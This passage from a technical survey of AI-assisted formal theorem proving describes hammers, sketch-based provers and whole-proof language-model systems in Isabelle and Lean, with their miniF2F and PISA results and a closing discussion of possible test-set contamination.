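Run separately, the model and Sledgehammer prove about 48.8% of the library's theorems between them. Thor scored 8.2 points higher because it also proved theorems that neither could prove alone. One example is the theorem that deleting the largest element of a certain kind of tree reduces its size by one. The model chose a suitable form of induction and simplified the resulting cases, and Sledgehammer then proved a remaining case.

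On miniF2F, Thor's advantage over the two separate methods was only 2.4 points, or six problems, probably because competition problems need few premises. Jiang and colleagues found that Thor did about as well as the plain model on library theorems whose proofs used at most one premise, but proved several times as many of the theorems whose proofs used more. Even so, Thor's 29.9% on miniF2F matched the 29.6% that Polu and colleagues' prover scored in Lean with one attempt after expert iteration, and Thor used much less computation.

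Thor also improved by training on its own proofs. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) used Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, to translate 3,908 problems from the MATH training set into Isabelle. Isabelle accepted 3,363 of the translations as well-formed statements. Thor proved 782 of them, trained on those proofs, and then proved 1,011. Its score on the miniF2F test set rose from 29.9% to 34.0% after one round of training and to 35.2% after two.

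Wu and colleagues checked a sample of 150 translations and found only 38 that were perfect. Thor improved anyway because proofs of mistranslated statements can still be useful training data, as with AlphaProof. The translations also outnumbered Polu and colleagues' handwritten statements by ten to one.

### Magnushammer: learning which premises to use

Mikuła and colleagues replaced Sledgehammer's method of choosing premises with a neural network. Their tool, Magnushammer, first compares vectors for the proof state and the available facts, as ReProver does in Lean, and keeps the 1,024 closest facts. A slower network then processes the state together with each of these facts and reranks them. This second step is more accurate because it can compare the details of the two texts, but it would take too long to run on the whole library.

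Magnushammer passes the highest-ranked facts directly to Isabelle's tactics instead of translating the goal and reconstructing a solver's proof. One of these tactics, `smt`, still runs a solver such as Z3. Nobody knows in advance how many facts a tactic will need, so Magnushammer tries the top 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024, with two seconds for each attempt. It used as many as 36 tactics.

The network learned from 4.4 million pairs of a proof state and a useful premise. About a quarter came from human proofs, and the rest from alternative proofs that Sledgehammer found. Training also included facts that the proof hadn't used, which the network learned to rank lower. A pre-trained version needed only about 4,000 pairs to beat Sledgehammer on PISA.

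Mikuła and colleagues tested Magnushammer both by itself, where a single step has to prove the whole theorem, and as a replacement for Sledgehammer in Thor.

| Method | PISA | miniF2F test half |
|---|---|---|
| Sledgehammer | 38.3% | 20.9% (with the 11 tactics) |
| Magnushammer | 59.5% | 34.0% |
| Thor with Sledgehammer | 57.0% | 29.9% |
| Thor with Magnushammer | 71.0% | 37.3% |

Sledgehammer's 38.3% on PISA is well above the 25.7% that Jiang and colleagues had measured, so its score evidently depends on the set-up. Comparing Magnushammer with BM25, a standard method that ranks texts by the words they share, gives a better measure of what the network contributes. With the same tactics and amount of computation, the premises BM25 chose led to proofs of 30.6% of the PISA theorems, about half as many as Magnushammer proved.

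There is no such comparison for miniF2F, and some of the gain there probably comes from trying more tactics. Magnushammer alone solved 83 of the 244 test problems in a single step. In Thor, where a language model could build longer proofs, it solved 91, though with less computation for each call. So even with well-chosen premises, searching over several steps added little on these problems, whereas it added more than 11 points on PISA.

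### Hammers for Lean

In the early 2020s, Lean had no general hammer. Its logic is close to Coq's and poses the same difficulties, so a hammer for Lean also needed a good translation and a way to rebuild proofs. *Lean-auto* (Qian, Clune and colleagues, 2025) supplied the translation, but could fully rebuild proofs from only one of the three types of solver tested. For the other two, Lean marked the goal as solved but warned the user that the result depended on the solver being correct.

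*Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (Zhu, Clune and colleagues, 2025) introduced LeanHammer, the first complete hammer for Lean. A network with 82 million parameters ranks the library's theorems. Aesop, an existing Lean tactic that searches for short proofs, splits up the goal and applies some of these theorems directly. For the goals that remain, Lean-auto translates the 16 highest-ranked theorems for Zipperposition, a solver for higher-order logic. If Zipperposition finds a proof, Duper, a weaker prover written in Lean, receives only the theorems used in that proof and finds one that Lean's kernel can check.

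In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, the goal is to prove that, for integers x and y, y and gcd(x, y) are equal up to sign exactly when y divides x. Aesop splits this goal into two directions. To show that y divides x if y and gcd(x, y) are equal up to sign, Zipperposition needs two premises: gcd(x, y) divides x, and numbers that are equal up to sign divide the same numbers. Duper then proves this direction from these two premises alone.

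In the other direction, Zipperposition fails because it receives only the first 16 theorems on the list, and a crucial one is 18th. Aesop can use the first 32. It applies the missing theorem, that two numbers which divide each other are equal up to sign, and this leaves two easy goals. Zipperposition and Duper prove the first, that y divides gcd(x, y). The second, that gcd(x, y) divides y, is a library theorem.

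On 500 mathlib theorems that the network had not trained on, LeanHammer proved 30.1%, or 33.3% when it could try four versions of its procedure. It proved 16.9% with no premises at all, and 43.0% when Zhu and colleagues gave it the premises from the human proofs. Better premise selection could therefore add about 10 points at most. To find out where the rest of the failures came from, they recorded the outcome for the part of the tool that uses Zipperposition, without Aesop:

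| Outcome | Premises chosen by the network | Premises from the human proof |
|---|---|---|
| Translation failed | 26.7% | 21.7% |
| Zipperposition found no proof | 50.4% | 43.6% |
| Duper could not rebuild the proof | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Other error | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Proved | 21.3% | 33.1% |

LeanHammer failed most often in the solver, even when the solver had the right premises. Zhu and colleagues name induction and arithmetic among the causes. Translation failed for more than a fifth of the theorems, usually because they involved features of Lean's logic that Lean-auto didn't support. Rebuilding the proof, CoqHammer's main weakness, rarely failed. Almost all the theorems that LeanHammer proved have human proofs of only one or two lines, although a short proof in mathlib isn't always an easy one.

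Two hammers from October 2026 improve on the later stages. *Hammering with Vampire in Lean* (Bodingbauer and Kovács, 2026) connects Lean to Vampire and rebuilds Vampire's proofs step by step instead of searching for new ones. This required changes to Vampire because its proofs left out details that Lean needs, such as the order of the parts of a formula after each step. The tool, Vampire-Hammer, turns each step into a small lemma and joins the lemmas into a complete proof for the kernel. When it has no special procedure for a step, it calls `grind`, a general-purpose Lean tactic.

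Vampire-Hammer also has to account for empty types, which Lean allows. Vampire assumes that every type has at least one member, so from "every member of T is red" it can conclude that some member of T is red, which is false if T is empty. If a proof relies on this assumption and Vampire-Hammer can't find a member of the type, it tries to prove the goal separately for the case where the type is empty.

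With ten seconds for each theorem, Vampire-Hammer proved 96,289 of 196,083 mathlib theorems (49%), including 21,158 that none of the five other Lean tools tested could prove. Bodingbauer and Kovács gave every tool the premises from the human proofs, so the result is not comparable with LeanHammer's 33.3%, for which the network had to find the premises. They plan to add premise selection.

He, Zhang and Gupta's *crush* (2026) focuses on goals from program verification, many of which involve functions that take other functions as input. First-order solvers can't handle these directly, so the tool, also called crush, represents each function as an ordinary object and adds an operation "app" that applies it. For example, f(x) becomes app(f, x). Extra formulas state what app does for each function. The paper proves in Lean that this translation is sound for the part of the logic it models.

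Users can also add their own translation rules, for example to map a custom type onto one that the solver supports. crush checks that the types match but not that the rule preserves the meaning, so a mistaken rule can lead the solver to a false result. Rebuilding the proof for Lean's kernel protects against such results. Of 754 verification goals, the solver proved 709, and crush turned 693 of these results into proofs that the kernel accepted. `grind`, the best of the other tools that produce such proofs, proved 641.

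Zhu and colleagues tested their hammer on existing Lean libraries, as did Bodingbauer and Kovács, and He and colleagues tested theirs on verification goals, so none of these results can be compared with Sledgehammer's 10.4% on miniF2F. Still, LeanHammer's record on short proofs suggests that in competition mathematics it would suit the role Sledgehammer had in Isabelle, filling small gaps after a person or a language model had decided on the main steps.

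## Sketch-based provers: from informal proof to formal outline

In 2022, Jiang and colleagues introduced Draft, Sketch, and Prove, a pipeline in which language models plan the main steps of a proof and Sledgehammer tries to fill the gaps. They wanted to use mathematics written in ordinary language, which is far more plentiful than formal proof. The largest collection of formal proofs, Isabelle's, was less than 0.6 gigabytes.

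### One inequality in three stages

For each problem, the pipeline receives a statement in English and a formal statement in Isabelle.

1. Draft. A person or a language model writes an informal proof.
2. Sketch. Codex turns the draft into an outline in Isabelle, which states the intermediate claims but leaves gaps where their justifications should be. The prompt shows Codex three worked examples from a pool of 20 that the researchers prepared by hand.
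3. Prove. An automatic prover tries to fill each gap. It consists of Sledgehammer and the 11 standard tactics that had doubled Sledgehammer's score on miniF2F.

If the prover fills every gap, Isabelle checks the complete proof. If even one gap stays open, the attempt fails.

One miniF2F problem is to show that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for all real a. In the draft, this is first rearranged to 0 ≤ 28a² − 10a + 1. The next step is to complete the square: (a − 5/28)² = a² − (10/28)a + (5/28)². A square is never negative, so the right-hand side is at least 0. Multiplying it by 28 gives 0 ≤ 28a² − 10a + 25/28, which proves the result because 25/28 is less than 1.

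The sketch turns this into seven claims, each followed by a gap. (It states claim 6 first and puts claims 1 to 5 inside its proof, but the gaps are the same.)

| Claim in the sketch | What the prover has to justify |
|---|---|
| 1. (a − 5/28)² = a² − (10/28)a + (5/28)² | Expanding the brackets |
| 2. 0 ≤ a² − (10/28)a + (5/28)² | By claim 1, this is a square |
| 3. 0 ≤ 28a² − 10a + 28(5/28)² | Multiplying claim 2 by 28 |
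| 4. 0 ≤ 28a² − 10a + 28 · (5/28) · (5/28) | Writing the square as a product |
| 5. 0 ≤ 28a² − 10a + 25/28 | Working out the last term |
| 6. 0 ≤ 28a² − 10a + 1 | 25/28 is less than 1 |
| 7. 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 | Moving 10a to the other side |

The draft supplies the only step that takes insight, the choice of 5/28, so the prover doesn't have to invent anything in the third stage. Claims 3 to 5 come from a single sentence of the draft, "multiplying by 28 and simplifying", so each gap is tiny. Claims 3 to 7 are linear if a² counts as one unknown, and tactics for linear arithmetic should be able to prove them.

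### How much each stage contributed

Jiang and colleagues compared human drafts with drafts by Codex and by three sizes of Minerva, a Google model trained on mathematical text. They also removed parts of the pipeline one at a time. Every version of the pipeline had 100 attempts at each problem.

| Version | miniF2F test half |
|---|---|
| Automatic prover alone | 20.9% |
| Human drafts | 39.3% |
| Drafts by Minerva, 540 billion parameters | 38.9% |
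| Drafts by Minerva, 62 billion | 37.7% |
| Drafts by Minerva, 8 billion | 35.3% |
| Drafts by Codex | 35.3% |
| Human drafts, no comments in the sketches | 36.5% |
| No informal proof | 34.0% |
| Human drafts, no automatic prover | 30.3% |

The pipeline solved one fewer problem with drafts from the largest Minerva model than with human drafts. Removing the automatic prover lowered the success rate the most, by 9.0 percentage points. In that version, Codex wrote every justification itself and solved 154 of the 488 problems across both halves of miniF2F after 100 attempts. The full pipeline solved as many after seven attempts.

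Removing the informal proof lowered the score by 5.3 points, but it was still 13 points higher than the automatic prover's. Codex could therefore often outline a proof without a draft, and this accounts for most of the pipeline's gain. When Codex wrote its own drafts, it solved only three more test problems than it did without drafts.

The comments are sentences from the draft, copied into the sketch above the matching claims. Leaving them out lowered the score by 2.8 points on the test half and 4.9 points on the validation half. Removing both the comments and the draft lowered the validation score by less, 3.7 points, so differences of this size are partly due to chance.

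With human drafts, the pipeline stopped solving new problems after about 70 attempts. Each problem had only one human draft, and Codex always chose the most probable next token, so its sketches varied only with the worked examples in the prompt. Minerva wrote a new draft for each of its 100 attempts. When Jiang and colleagues doubled the number of sketches per problem to 200, the number of problems solved across both halves rose from 200 to 203 with human drafts and from 199 to 209 with drafts by the largest Minerva. For a fixed number of sketches, spreading them over as many drafts as possible worked best.

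Better drafts helped only up to a point. Drafts from the Minerva models with 62 and 540 billion parameters led to about the same number of proofs, although the larger model was better at mathematics. Jiang and colleagues concluded that sketching and proving had become the bottleneck.

### Valid proofs from wrong drafts

Isabelle checks only the formal proof, so a wrong draft can still lead to a valid proof. Jiang and colleagues read 50 Minerva drafts that had led to formal proofs, each for a different problem. They judged 29 to be correct, while 16 contained a clear mistake and 5 were nonsense that only restated the conclusion.

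In 13 of these 21 flawed cases, the sketch made little use of the draft, and the automatic prover could finish the proof without help. One problem was to show that 1529 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 6. Minerva's entire proof was that this is true "by definition". Codex also wrote no intermediate steps, and `auto` did the division.

In the other eight cases, Codex left out the mistake or corrected it. One of these problems was Bernoulli's inequality, 1 + nx ≤ (1 + x)ⁿ for every real x > −1 and natural number n. Minerva tried induction but started at n = 1, although the formal statement includes n = 0, and its algebra for the inductive step was wrong. Codex started at n = 0 and left the whole inductive step as a gap, which Sledgehammer filled by finding Bernoulli's inequality in Isabelle's library. Jiang and colleagues see such corrections as a sign that Codex had some understanding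 of the mathematics, but in this case most of the proof came from the library.

When a problem is too hard for the automatic prover alone, a formal proof is better evidence that the draft is sound. Of the 50 drafts, 27 were for such problems. Of these, 21 were correct and the other six had only small errors.

### A human proof that didn't help

The first problem of the first IMO, in 1959, is to prove that the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) is in lowest terms for every natural number n. The pipeline solved it when given a draft proof written by Minerva but not when given the human proof, even though both use the Euclidean algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeated division.

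Minerva wrote out the divisions:

21n + 4 = 1 · (14n + 3) + 7n + 1

14n + 3 = 2 · (7n + 1) + 1

Codex copied these equations into its sketch as claims, and `auto` proved both. Codex then added the claim that gcd(7n + 1, 1) = 1, which is also easy to prove, and finally that gcd(21n + 4, 14n + 3) = 1. The last claim left a much larger gap, which Sledgehammer filled by combining the equations with ten library facts that a language model would have been unlikely to name correctly.

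The human proof is one line: (21n + 4, 14n + 3) = (7n + 1, 14n + 3) = (7n + 1, 1) = 1, where (a, b) is the usual shorthand for the greatest common divisor of a and b. Codex copied the notation into a sketch, but in Isabelle (a, b) means an ordered pair. The first claim therefore implied that 21n + 4 equals 7n + 1, which is false for every natural number, so no prover could have filled the gap.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that human proofs may also leave gaps that are too large for an automatic prover. The failed sketch they print was mistranslated, so it isn't direct evidence for this. But Minerva's laborious proof avoided both problems, because its equations were easy to translate and gave Sledgehammer the premises it needed.

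### Lyra: repairing a failed sketch

The original pipeline discarded failed sketches. *Lyra* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) added two ways to repair them and used GPT-4 in place of Codex.

One of Lyra's repairs is to try the same 11 tactics and Sledgehammer whenever GPT-4's own justification for a step fails. For example, GPT-4 correctly claimed that if x leaves remainder 4 when divided by 19, then x = 19 · (x div 19) + 4, where "div" is integer division. The tactic it chose to justify the claim failed, but the tactic `arith` proves it.

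The other repair changes the claims. Lyra returns the failed sketch to GPT-4 with Isabelle's error messages and asks for a new version. It starts afresh after four revisions, so that a poor first sketch can't spoil all the later attempts. These are the scores on the miniF2F test half with 200 attempts:

| Repairs | Human drafts | GPT-4 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 40.9% |
| Replacing failed tactics | 45.9% | 45.0% |
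| Revising the sketch from error messages | 43.0% | 40.9% |
| Both | 51.2% | 47.9% |

With human drafts, 100 attempts and no repairs, GPT-4 scored 39.7%, only one problem more than Codex, the weaker model. Revising sketches in response to error messages also helped little by itself, and it lowered the score on the validation half. Each revision takes the place of a fresh sketch, so 200 attempts included only 40 new starts. Revision helped much more once Lyra also replaced failed tactics, probably because the remaining errors were more often in the claims.

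Lyra solved a problem from the 1974 IMO that earlier systems had not. Take positive numbers a, b, c and d whose sum is T, and let

S = a/(T − c) + b/(T − d) + c/(T − a) + d/(T − b).

Contestants had to find all possible values of S, which are the numbers between 1 and 2. The sketch proves S > 1 by replacing every denominator with T, which makes each fraction smaller and their sum exactly 1. For S < 2, it removes a second number from each denominator, so that the fractions grow and add up to 2. The human draft also includes a longer argument that S can take every value in between, which the sketch omits because miniF2F's version of the problem asks only for the two bounds.

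### LEGO-Prover: keeping the lemmas

Draft, Sketch, and Prove treats every problem separately, so it cannot reuse a lemma proved for an earlier one. LEGO-Prover (Wang, Xin and colleagues, 2023) stores such lemmas in a library that grows as the system works.

Before writing a sketch, the system has ChatGPT break the draft into smaller steps and list lemmas that might help. It searches the library for similar lemmas and adds the best matches to the prompt. ChatGPT then writes a complete Isabelle file, which can include new lemmas before the main theorem. Every lemma that Isabelle accepts goes into the library, even if the main proof fails.

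A second part of the program works only on the library. It tries to prove the lemmas that ChatGPT proposed and rewrites existing lemmas to make them more general or more complex. The final library held 22,532 lemmas, only about a tenth of which came from attempts at the problems.

A retrieved lemma can be useful even when it doesn't fit the problem exactly. One AMC problem asks for the product of (4k + 4)/(4k) for k from 1 to 501, which is 502. The system retrieved a lemma, proved by induction, about the product of the numbers 4k. ChatGPT used it as a model for a new lemma, that the product of (ak + a)/(ak) for k from 1 to n is n + 1. In another case, the stored lemma, x + 1/(2x) ≥ √2 for positive x, was little more than a rearrangement of the problem, and ChatGPT copied it directly into its proof.

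With 100 attempts, LEGO-Prover solved 50.0% of the test problems when given human drafts and 45.5% when given drafts by GPT-4. The library accounts for a fairly small share of this. On the validation half, with 50 attempts, the system solved 50.4% of the problems with the library and 47.1% without it, a difference of eight problems. Even this comparison favours the library, because eight of every eleven processes worked on the library, and the version without it did not get that computation for extra attempts. About a quarter of the system's solutions to validation problems used a retrieved lemma, and half of those copied the lemma.

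The program that expanded the library used miniF2F's problem statements to decide which lemmas might be useful. The system thus prepared for the problems in the test, somewhat as Lample and colleagues' prover did by training on the validation half.

### POETRY: outlines inside outlines

Largely the same group then built POETRY, a step prover that writes sketches without an informal draft or Sledgehammer. In *Proving Theorems Recursively*, Wang, Xin and colleagues (2024) wanted to keep a step prover from spending all its time on the details of an intermediate claim that turns out to be useless, which can happen with best-first search.

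Whenever POETRY's model proposes an intermediate claim, it adds "sorry", the placeholder for a missing proof, and carries on with the main argument. Once Isabelle accepts an outline of the whole proof, POETRY goes down a level and searches for a proof of each claim left unproved. It does this in the same way, so these proofs can contain unproved claims of their own. If POETRY can't prove a claim, it returns to the level above and looks for a different outline.

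A valid outline can be impossible to complete. To prove that a + b = b + a, for example, an outline could claim that a = b. The theorem follows from this claim, so Isabelle accepts the outline, but the claim is false in general. The mistake shows up only at the next level, when POETRY fails to prove the claim.

POETRY's 1.3-billion-parameter model learned from human proofs that the researchers had split by level. For comparison, they trained the same model to write proofs in the ordinary order, without postponing anything. With one attempt per problem, POETRY solved 42.2% of the miniF2F test problems, compared with 37.3% for the ordinary version. On PISA, the set of Isabelle library theorems, the scores were 49.6% and 48.9%. Most of those theorems have human proofs with only one level, for which the two methods are nearly identical.

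Recursion had a bigger effect on proof length. On miniF2F, the ordinary version's longest proof had three steps, while POETRY's had 18. In one PISA example, POETRY found an 11-step proof in 71 seconds by dividing it into three outlines of at most four steps each. The ordinary version also found the right first two steps but ran out of time before returning to them.

Some of POETRY's lead over older provers came from beam search, which guarantees that the tactics it generates are all different. Both the recursive and the ordinary version used it. When *Proving Theorems Recursively* replaced beam search with random sampling in the ordinary version, the score fell from 37.3% to 31.5%, a larger change than recursion made.

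### DSP+: the same pipeline with newer models

Draft, Sketch, and Prove depended heavily on Isabelle. *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that two attempts to rebuild it in Lean 4 reached at most 28% and 31% on miniF2F, even with newer language models. The paper attributes the low scores to Lean's Aesop, which filled the gaps in the sketches and was weaker than Isabelle's Sledgehammer. The original pipeline solved 4 of the 640 Putnam problems in Isabelle.

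Their own version, DSP+, keeps the three stages but changes how each one works:

- The draft comes from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. DSP+ discards this preliminary reasoning and passes on only a short list of steps.
- DeepSeek-V3, a general model, writes the sketch and notes which hypotheses each claim should need, so that the prover doesn't have to sort through all of them. If Lean rejects the statement of a claim, DSP+ removes it along with the lines that depend on it. If only a justification is faulty, DSP+ turns it back into a gap.
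- BFS-Prover, a step prover with 7 billion parameters, fills the gaps. It suggests tactics inside Aesop's search, alongside Lean's standard ones.

Cao and colleagues built DSP+ without training any models of their own. It solved 52.5% of the miniF2F test problems with one attempt, 74.2% with 128 and 79.5% with 1,024. When DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, wrote the drafts, the result with 1,024 attempts rose to 80.7%. Six combinations of models and settings together solved 83.6%.

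The replacement in the third stage mattered most. When Cao and colleagues removed BFS-Prover and left only common tactics to fill the gaps, the score with 128 attempts fell from 74.2% to 47.5%. BFS-Prover had solved 70.8% of the test problems by itself with a very large search. The sketches thus added about 9 points to its score, though the two figures come from different amounts of computation.

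DSP+ solved more problems without human drafts than with them, whereas in 2022 human drafts had worked slightly better than the best model's. Cao and colleagues also found eight misformalised problems in miniF2F by examining claims in the sketches that gave odd results in the third stage.

### Hilbert: splitting the claims that remain

DSP+ still divides a problem only once, so the whole attempt fails if one of the claims is too hard for BFS-Prover. *Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) combines the informal drafts of the original pipeline with recursion like POETRY's, so that a difficult claim gets its own draft and sketch.

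Hilbert first gives the theorem to a specialised prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, which writes whole Lean proofs and gets four attempts. If they all fail, the following steps begin:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's general model, describes theorems that might help, and a search tool looks for them in mathlib. Gemini then writes an informal proof and a Lean sketch.
2. Gemini turns each claim in the sketch into a separate theorem. Lean checks that these theorems together imply the original one.
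3. The specialised prover makes four attempts at each claim.
4. If they fail, Gemini judges whether the claim is true and correctly stated. If it finds a fault, such as a missing hypothesis, the process returns to the sketch.
5. If the claim seems sound, Gemini tries to write a short proof, using Lean's error messages to correct it.
6. Any claim that is still unproved goes back to step 1 as a new problem, to a depth of at most five levels.

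The fourth step deals with the weakness in POETRY's outlines. Gemini can catch a false claim like a = b before the system starts a long search for a proof, although Gemini may misjudge the claim.

The order of work is still that of 2022, but every component is new:

| | Draft, Sketch, and Prove | DSP+ | Hilbert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof assistant | Isabelle | Lean | Lean |
| Draft | Human, Minerva or Codex | QwQ-32B or DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
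| Sketch | Codex | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Filling the gaps | Tactics and Sledgehammer | BFS-Prover with Aesop | Goedel-Prover-V2, then Gemini |
| If a gap stays open | Attempt fails | Attempt fails | New draft and sketch for that claim |
| miniF2F test half | 39.3% | 80.7% | 99.2% |

Hilbert solved 242 of the 244 problems in the miniF2F test set and 70% of PutnamBench. It must have used a corrected version of miniF2F, since Ospanov and colleagues found 13 statements that were impossible to prove in the test half of the version they examined.

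Most of the improvement from recursion came within the first two levels. The specialised prover alone solved 75% with four attempts. Two levels of sketches raised this to 98.4%, and three levels to 98.7%. However, Goedel-Prover-V2 could already reach 92.2% without sketches if it had 8,192 attempts.

Varambally and colleagues also tested Hilbert with other models. With a much weaker specialised prover, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2, it still solved 98.4%. When they kept Goedel-Prover-V2 but replaced Gemini with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the score fell to 90.8%. The model that plans the proof therefore matters more in Hilbert than the one that fills the gaps. In 2022, by contrast, better drafts had soon stopped helping because the later stages limited the results.

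Hilbert uses much more computation than was used in 2022, when each problem got 100 sketches. On problems that needed a sketch, it called Gemini an average of 548 times and the specialised prover 391 times. The hardest problem took 22.8 million tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. Without searching mathlib, Hilbert called Gemini 862 times on average and scored slightly lower, at 97.9%.

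### Gödel's Poetry

*Gödel's Poetry* (Davis, 2025) presents an open-source system with a similar design. It takes its recursion from POETRY and its search for useful theorems from Hilbert. Goedel-Prover-V2 attempts each theorem directly, and GPT-5 writes a sketch if that fails. An ordinary program then finds the gaps in the sketch by analysing the structure of the Lean code, a task that Hilbert gives to Gemini. Sketches can be nested 20 levels deep, and if that isn't enough, the system returns to an earlier level and tries a different sketch.

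The 90.4% that Davis reported on miniF2F is the score of Goedel-Prover-V2 with its usual error correction, before any sketching. Davis said that recursion improves the result significantly but had not yet fully benchmarked it.

One of the printed examples shows that a sketch can be flawed even when its claims are true. The theorem is that for every n there is a prime larger than n. GPT-5's sketch follows Euclid's proof, which multiplies all the primes up to n, adds 1, and takes a prime that divides the result. Of the sketch's five claims, the first two are identical and state only that the product exists, while the fifth is the theorem itself. Lean can confirm that the claims imply the theorem, but this is true of any sketch that includes the theorem among its claims, so the check doesn't show whether the remaining work has become easier.

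## General language models that write and repair whole proofs

The simplest way to use a model is to ask it for a complete proof, as Hilbert does before it turns to sketches. This worked badly in 2023 but well by 2025.

The prompt contains instructions, a few theorems with their proofs, and the theorem to prove. The model writes a full proof, and the proof assistant checks it. If the check fails, the program sends the same prompt again. This helps only if the model's answers vary, which depends on a setting called temperature. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable next token, so it tends to write the same proof every time.

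In *An In-Context Learning Agent for Formal Theorem-Proving*, Thakur, Tsoukalas and colleagues (2023) tried this method on the 244 miniF2F test problems in Lean 3. GPT-4 solved 33 (13.5%) with one attempt per problem, and 39 with up to 60 attempts at a higher temperature. The fixed list of 17 Lean tactics, with no language model, had solved 44. GPT-3.5, an older model, solved seven, and CodeLlama, an open model for writing code, solved none.

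In one failed proof, GPT-4 tried to show that if x leaves remainder 0 when divided by 2, then so does x². It began by citing a library theorem that 2 · (x/2) = x whenever 2 divides x, and gave the hypothesis that the remainder is 0 as evidence that 2 divides x. Mathematicians treat these two conditions as the same fact, but they are different statements in Lean, and the proof needed a step to get from one to the other. GPT-4 got no feedback from Lean while writing, so it added three more tactics that relied on the faulty line. A step prover would have received the error message immediately and tried something else. The problem is worse for longer proofs, because a single wrong tactic makes the whole attempt fail.

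### Baldur

In *Baldur*, First and Ringer (2023) trained a model to write whole proofs instead of relying on a prompt. They started with Minerva, the Google model that had written drafts for Draft, Sketch, and Prove, and trained it on the Isabelle library proofs in PISA. Earlier training sets paired each proof state with the next step. First and Ringer joined the steps and omitted the proof states, so each example paired a theorem with its complete proof. They argue that omitting the states loses little in Isabelle because of its declarative style.

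One test theorem is that if f(0) = 0 and f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), then applying f to a sum over a set A gives the same result as applying f to each term and then adding. The human proof treats finite and infinite sets separately and uses induction for the finite ones. Baldur's one-line proof uses a special induction rule that covers both cases. Sledgehammer can't prove this theorem by default because the proof needs induction.

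Baldur has a second model for repairing failed proofs. To create its training data, First and Ringer ran the first model once on every training theorem and kept the failed proofs with Isabelle's error messages. The repair model received the theorem, the failed proof and the error message, and learned to produce the human proof. That proof may look nothing like the failed one, so the model learned to use the failure as a hint for a new proof. In another attempt at the theorem about f, Baldur used ordinary induction, and Isabelle returned the error "unable to figure out induct rule", which identifies both the faulty line and the reason it failed.

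These are the results on 6,336 library theorems:

| Version of Baldur | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, theorem only | 34.8% | 40.7% |
| The same, with half the attempts used for repairs | 36.3% | – |
| 8 billion parameters, with the preceding text of the file | 40.9% | 47.5% |
| 62 billion parameters, with the preceding text | 42.2% | 47.9% |

Repairing failed proofs raised the share of theorems proved by 1.5 percentage points over writing fresh proofs with the same number of attempts. When First and Ringer trained a repair model without the error messages, it proved no more theorems than writing fresh proofs did, so the gain came from the messages.

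The text before the theorem in its file helped much more. First and Ringer looked at five theorems that Baldur could prove only with this text, and for three of them it had copied and adapted a nearby proof. They did not test Baldur on miniF2F, and the gain might not carry over because competition problems are usually self-contained.

The smaller model without the extra text did slightly better than the 39.0% scored by the step prover that Jiang and colleagues had used as a baseline for Thor. It also needed only 35 seconds per theorem on specialised hardware, instead of 216, because it didn't have to wait for Isabelle after every step. Thor scored higher, at 57.0%, but often on different theorems. Together, Thor and Baldur proved 65.7%.

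### COPRA: one tactic per query

COPRA, which Thakur and colleagues built around GPT-4, returns to single steps. It needs no training. Instead, a program keeps a record of the search and puts the useful parts of it into each prompt:

1. The program searches mathlib for theorems that share words with the current goal.
2. It sends GPT-4 the open goals, the tactics that led to them, the tactics that have already failed there, the last error message and the theorems it found.
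3. GPT-4 replies with one tactic, and Lean runs it.
4. If Lean reports an error, the program adds the tactic to the list of failures and asks again. It does the same if every goal of an earlier state reappears with no new hypotheses, since the search would then be going in circles.
5. If the tactic makes progress, the program continues from the new state. After a few unsuccessful queries, it backtracks to the previous state and tries another tactic there.

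GPT-f ranks all its open goals and can jump between them. COPRA follows one line of argument until it gets stuck. On the theorem about the remainder of x², where h is the hypothesis that x % 2 = 0 and % gives the remainder, it went as follows:

| Query | GPT-4's tactic | Lean's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `rw h` | Error: the goal, x · x % 2 = 0, does not contain x % 2 |
| 2 | `apply nat.mul_mod_right` | Error: the goal does not have the form m · n % m = 0 |
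| 3 | `rw nat.mul_mod` | New goal: (x % 2) · (x % 2) % 2 = 0 |
| 4 | `rw h` | New goal: 0 · 0 % 2 = 0 |

The tactic `rw h` fails at first but works on the second try, after GPT-4 has put the goal into the right form. The rest of the proof is trivial.

Thakur and colleagues limited COPRA to 60 queries and ten minutes per problem, mainly because GPT-4 was expensive. Its results on the miniF2F test problems were:

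| Method | Problems solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, whole proof, one attempt | 33 | 13.5% |
| COPRA without backtracking | 60 | 24.6% |
| COPRA without library theorems | 65 | 26.6% |
| COPRA with library theorems | 71 | 29.1% |
| COPRA with library theorems and informal proofs | 73 | 29.9% |
| The same, with 100 queries and 20 minutes | 75 | 30.7% |

Most of the improvement came from showing GPT-4 the goals and errors, and backtracking added only five problems. The last few rows are harder to interpret because some of the gain may come from fresh starts. COPRA always tried a problem without library theorems first, then used its remaining queries to start again with them, and then with an informal proof written by GPT-4.

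ReProver solved 25.0% of the problems in the same tests. It averaged about 1,000 queries per problem, compared with 38 for COPRA with library theorems, but its model was much smaller and answered far faster. COPRA solved only 22 problems when it used GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4.

### Had GPT-4 seen the problems before?

In *COPRA*, a thread on the Lean community's forum, Morrison, Rute and Yang (2023) discussed whether GPT-4 might already have seen the test material. Jason Rute first raised this about CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof in Coq, because Thakur and colleagues had also tested the COPRA system on theorems from that project. Rute then extended the objection to every pre-trained model tested on older theorems, including the one in the PACT paper, which Rute had co-written. The objection also applied to miniF2F, because informal solutions to its problems were online.

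Amitayush Thakur gave three reasons to think that COPRA wasn't simply reciting proofs GPT-4 had memorized. GPT-4 alone had proved only about half as many theorems as COPRA. GPT-4 had probably never trained on proof states, which appear only when someone runs a proof assistant. Most of COPRA's proofs also differed from the published ones.

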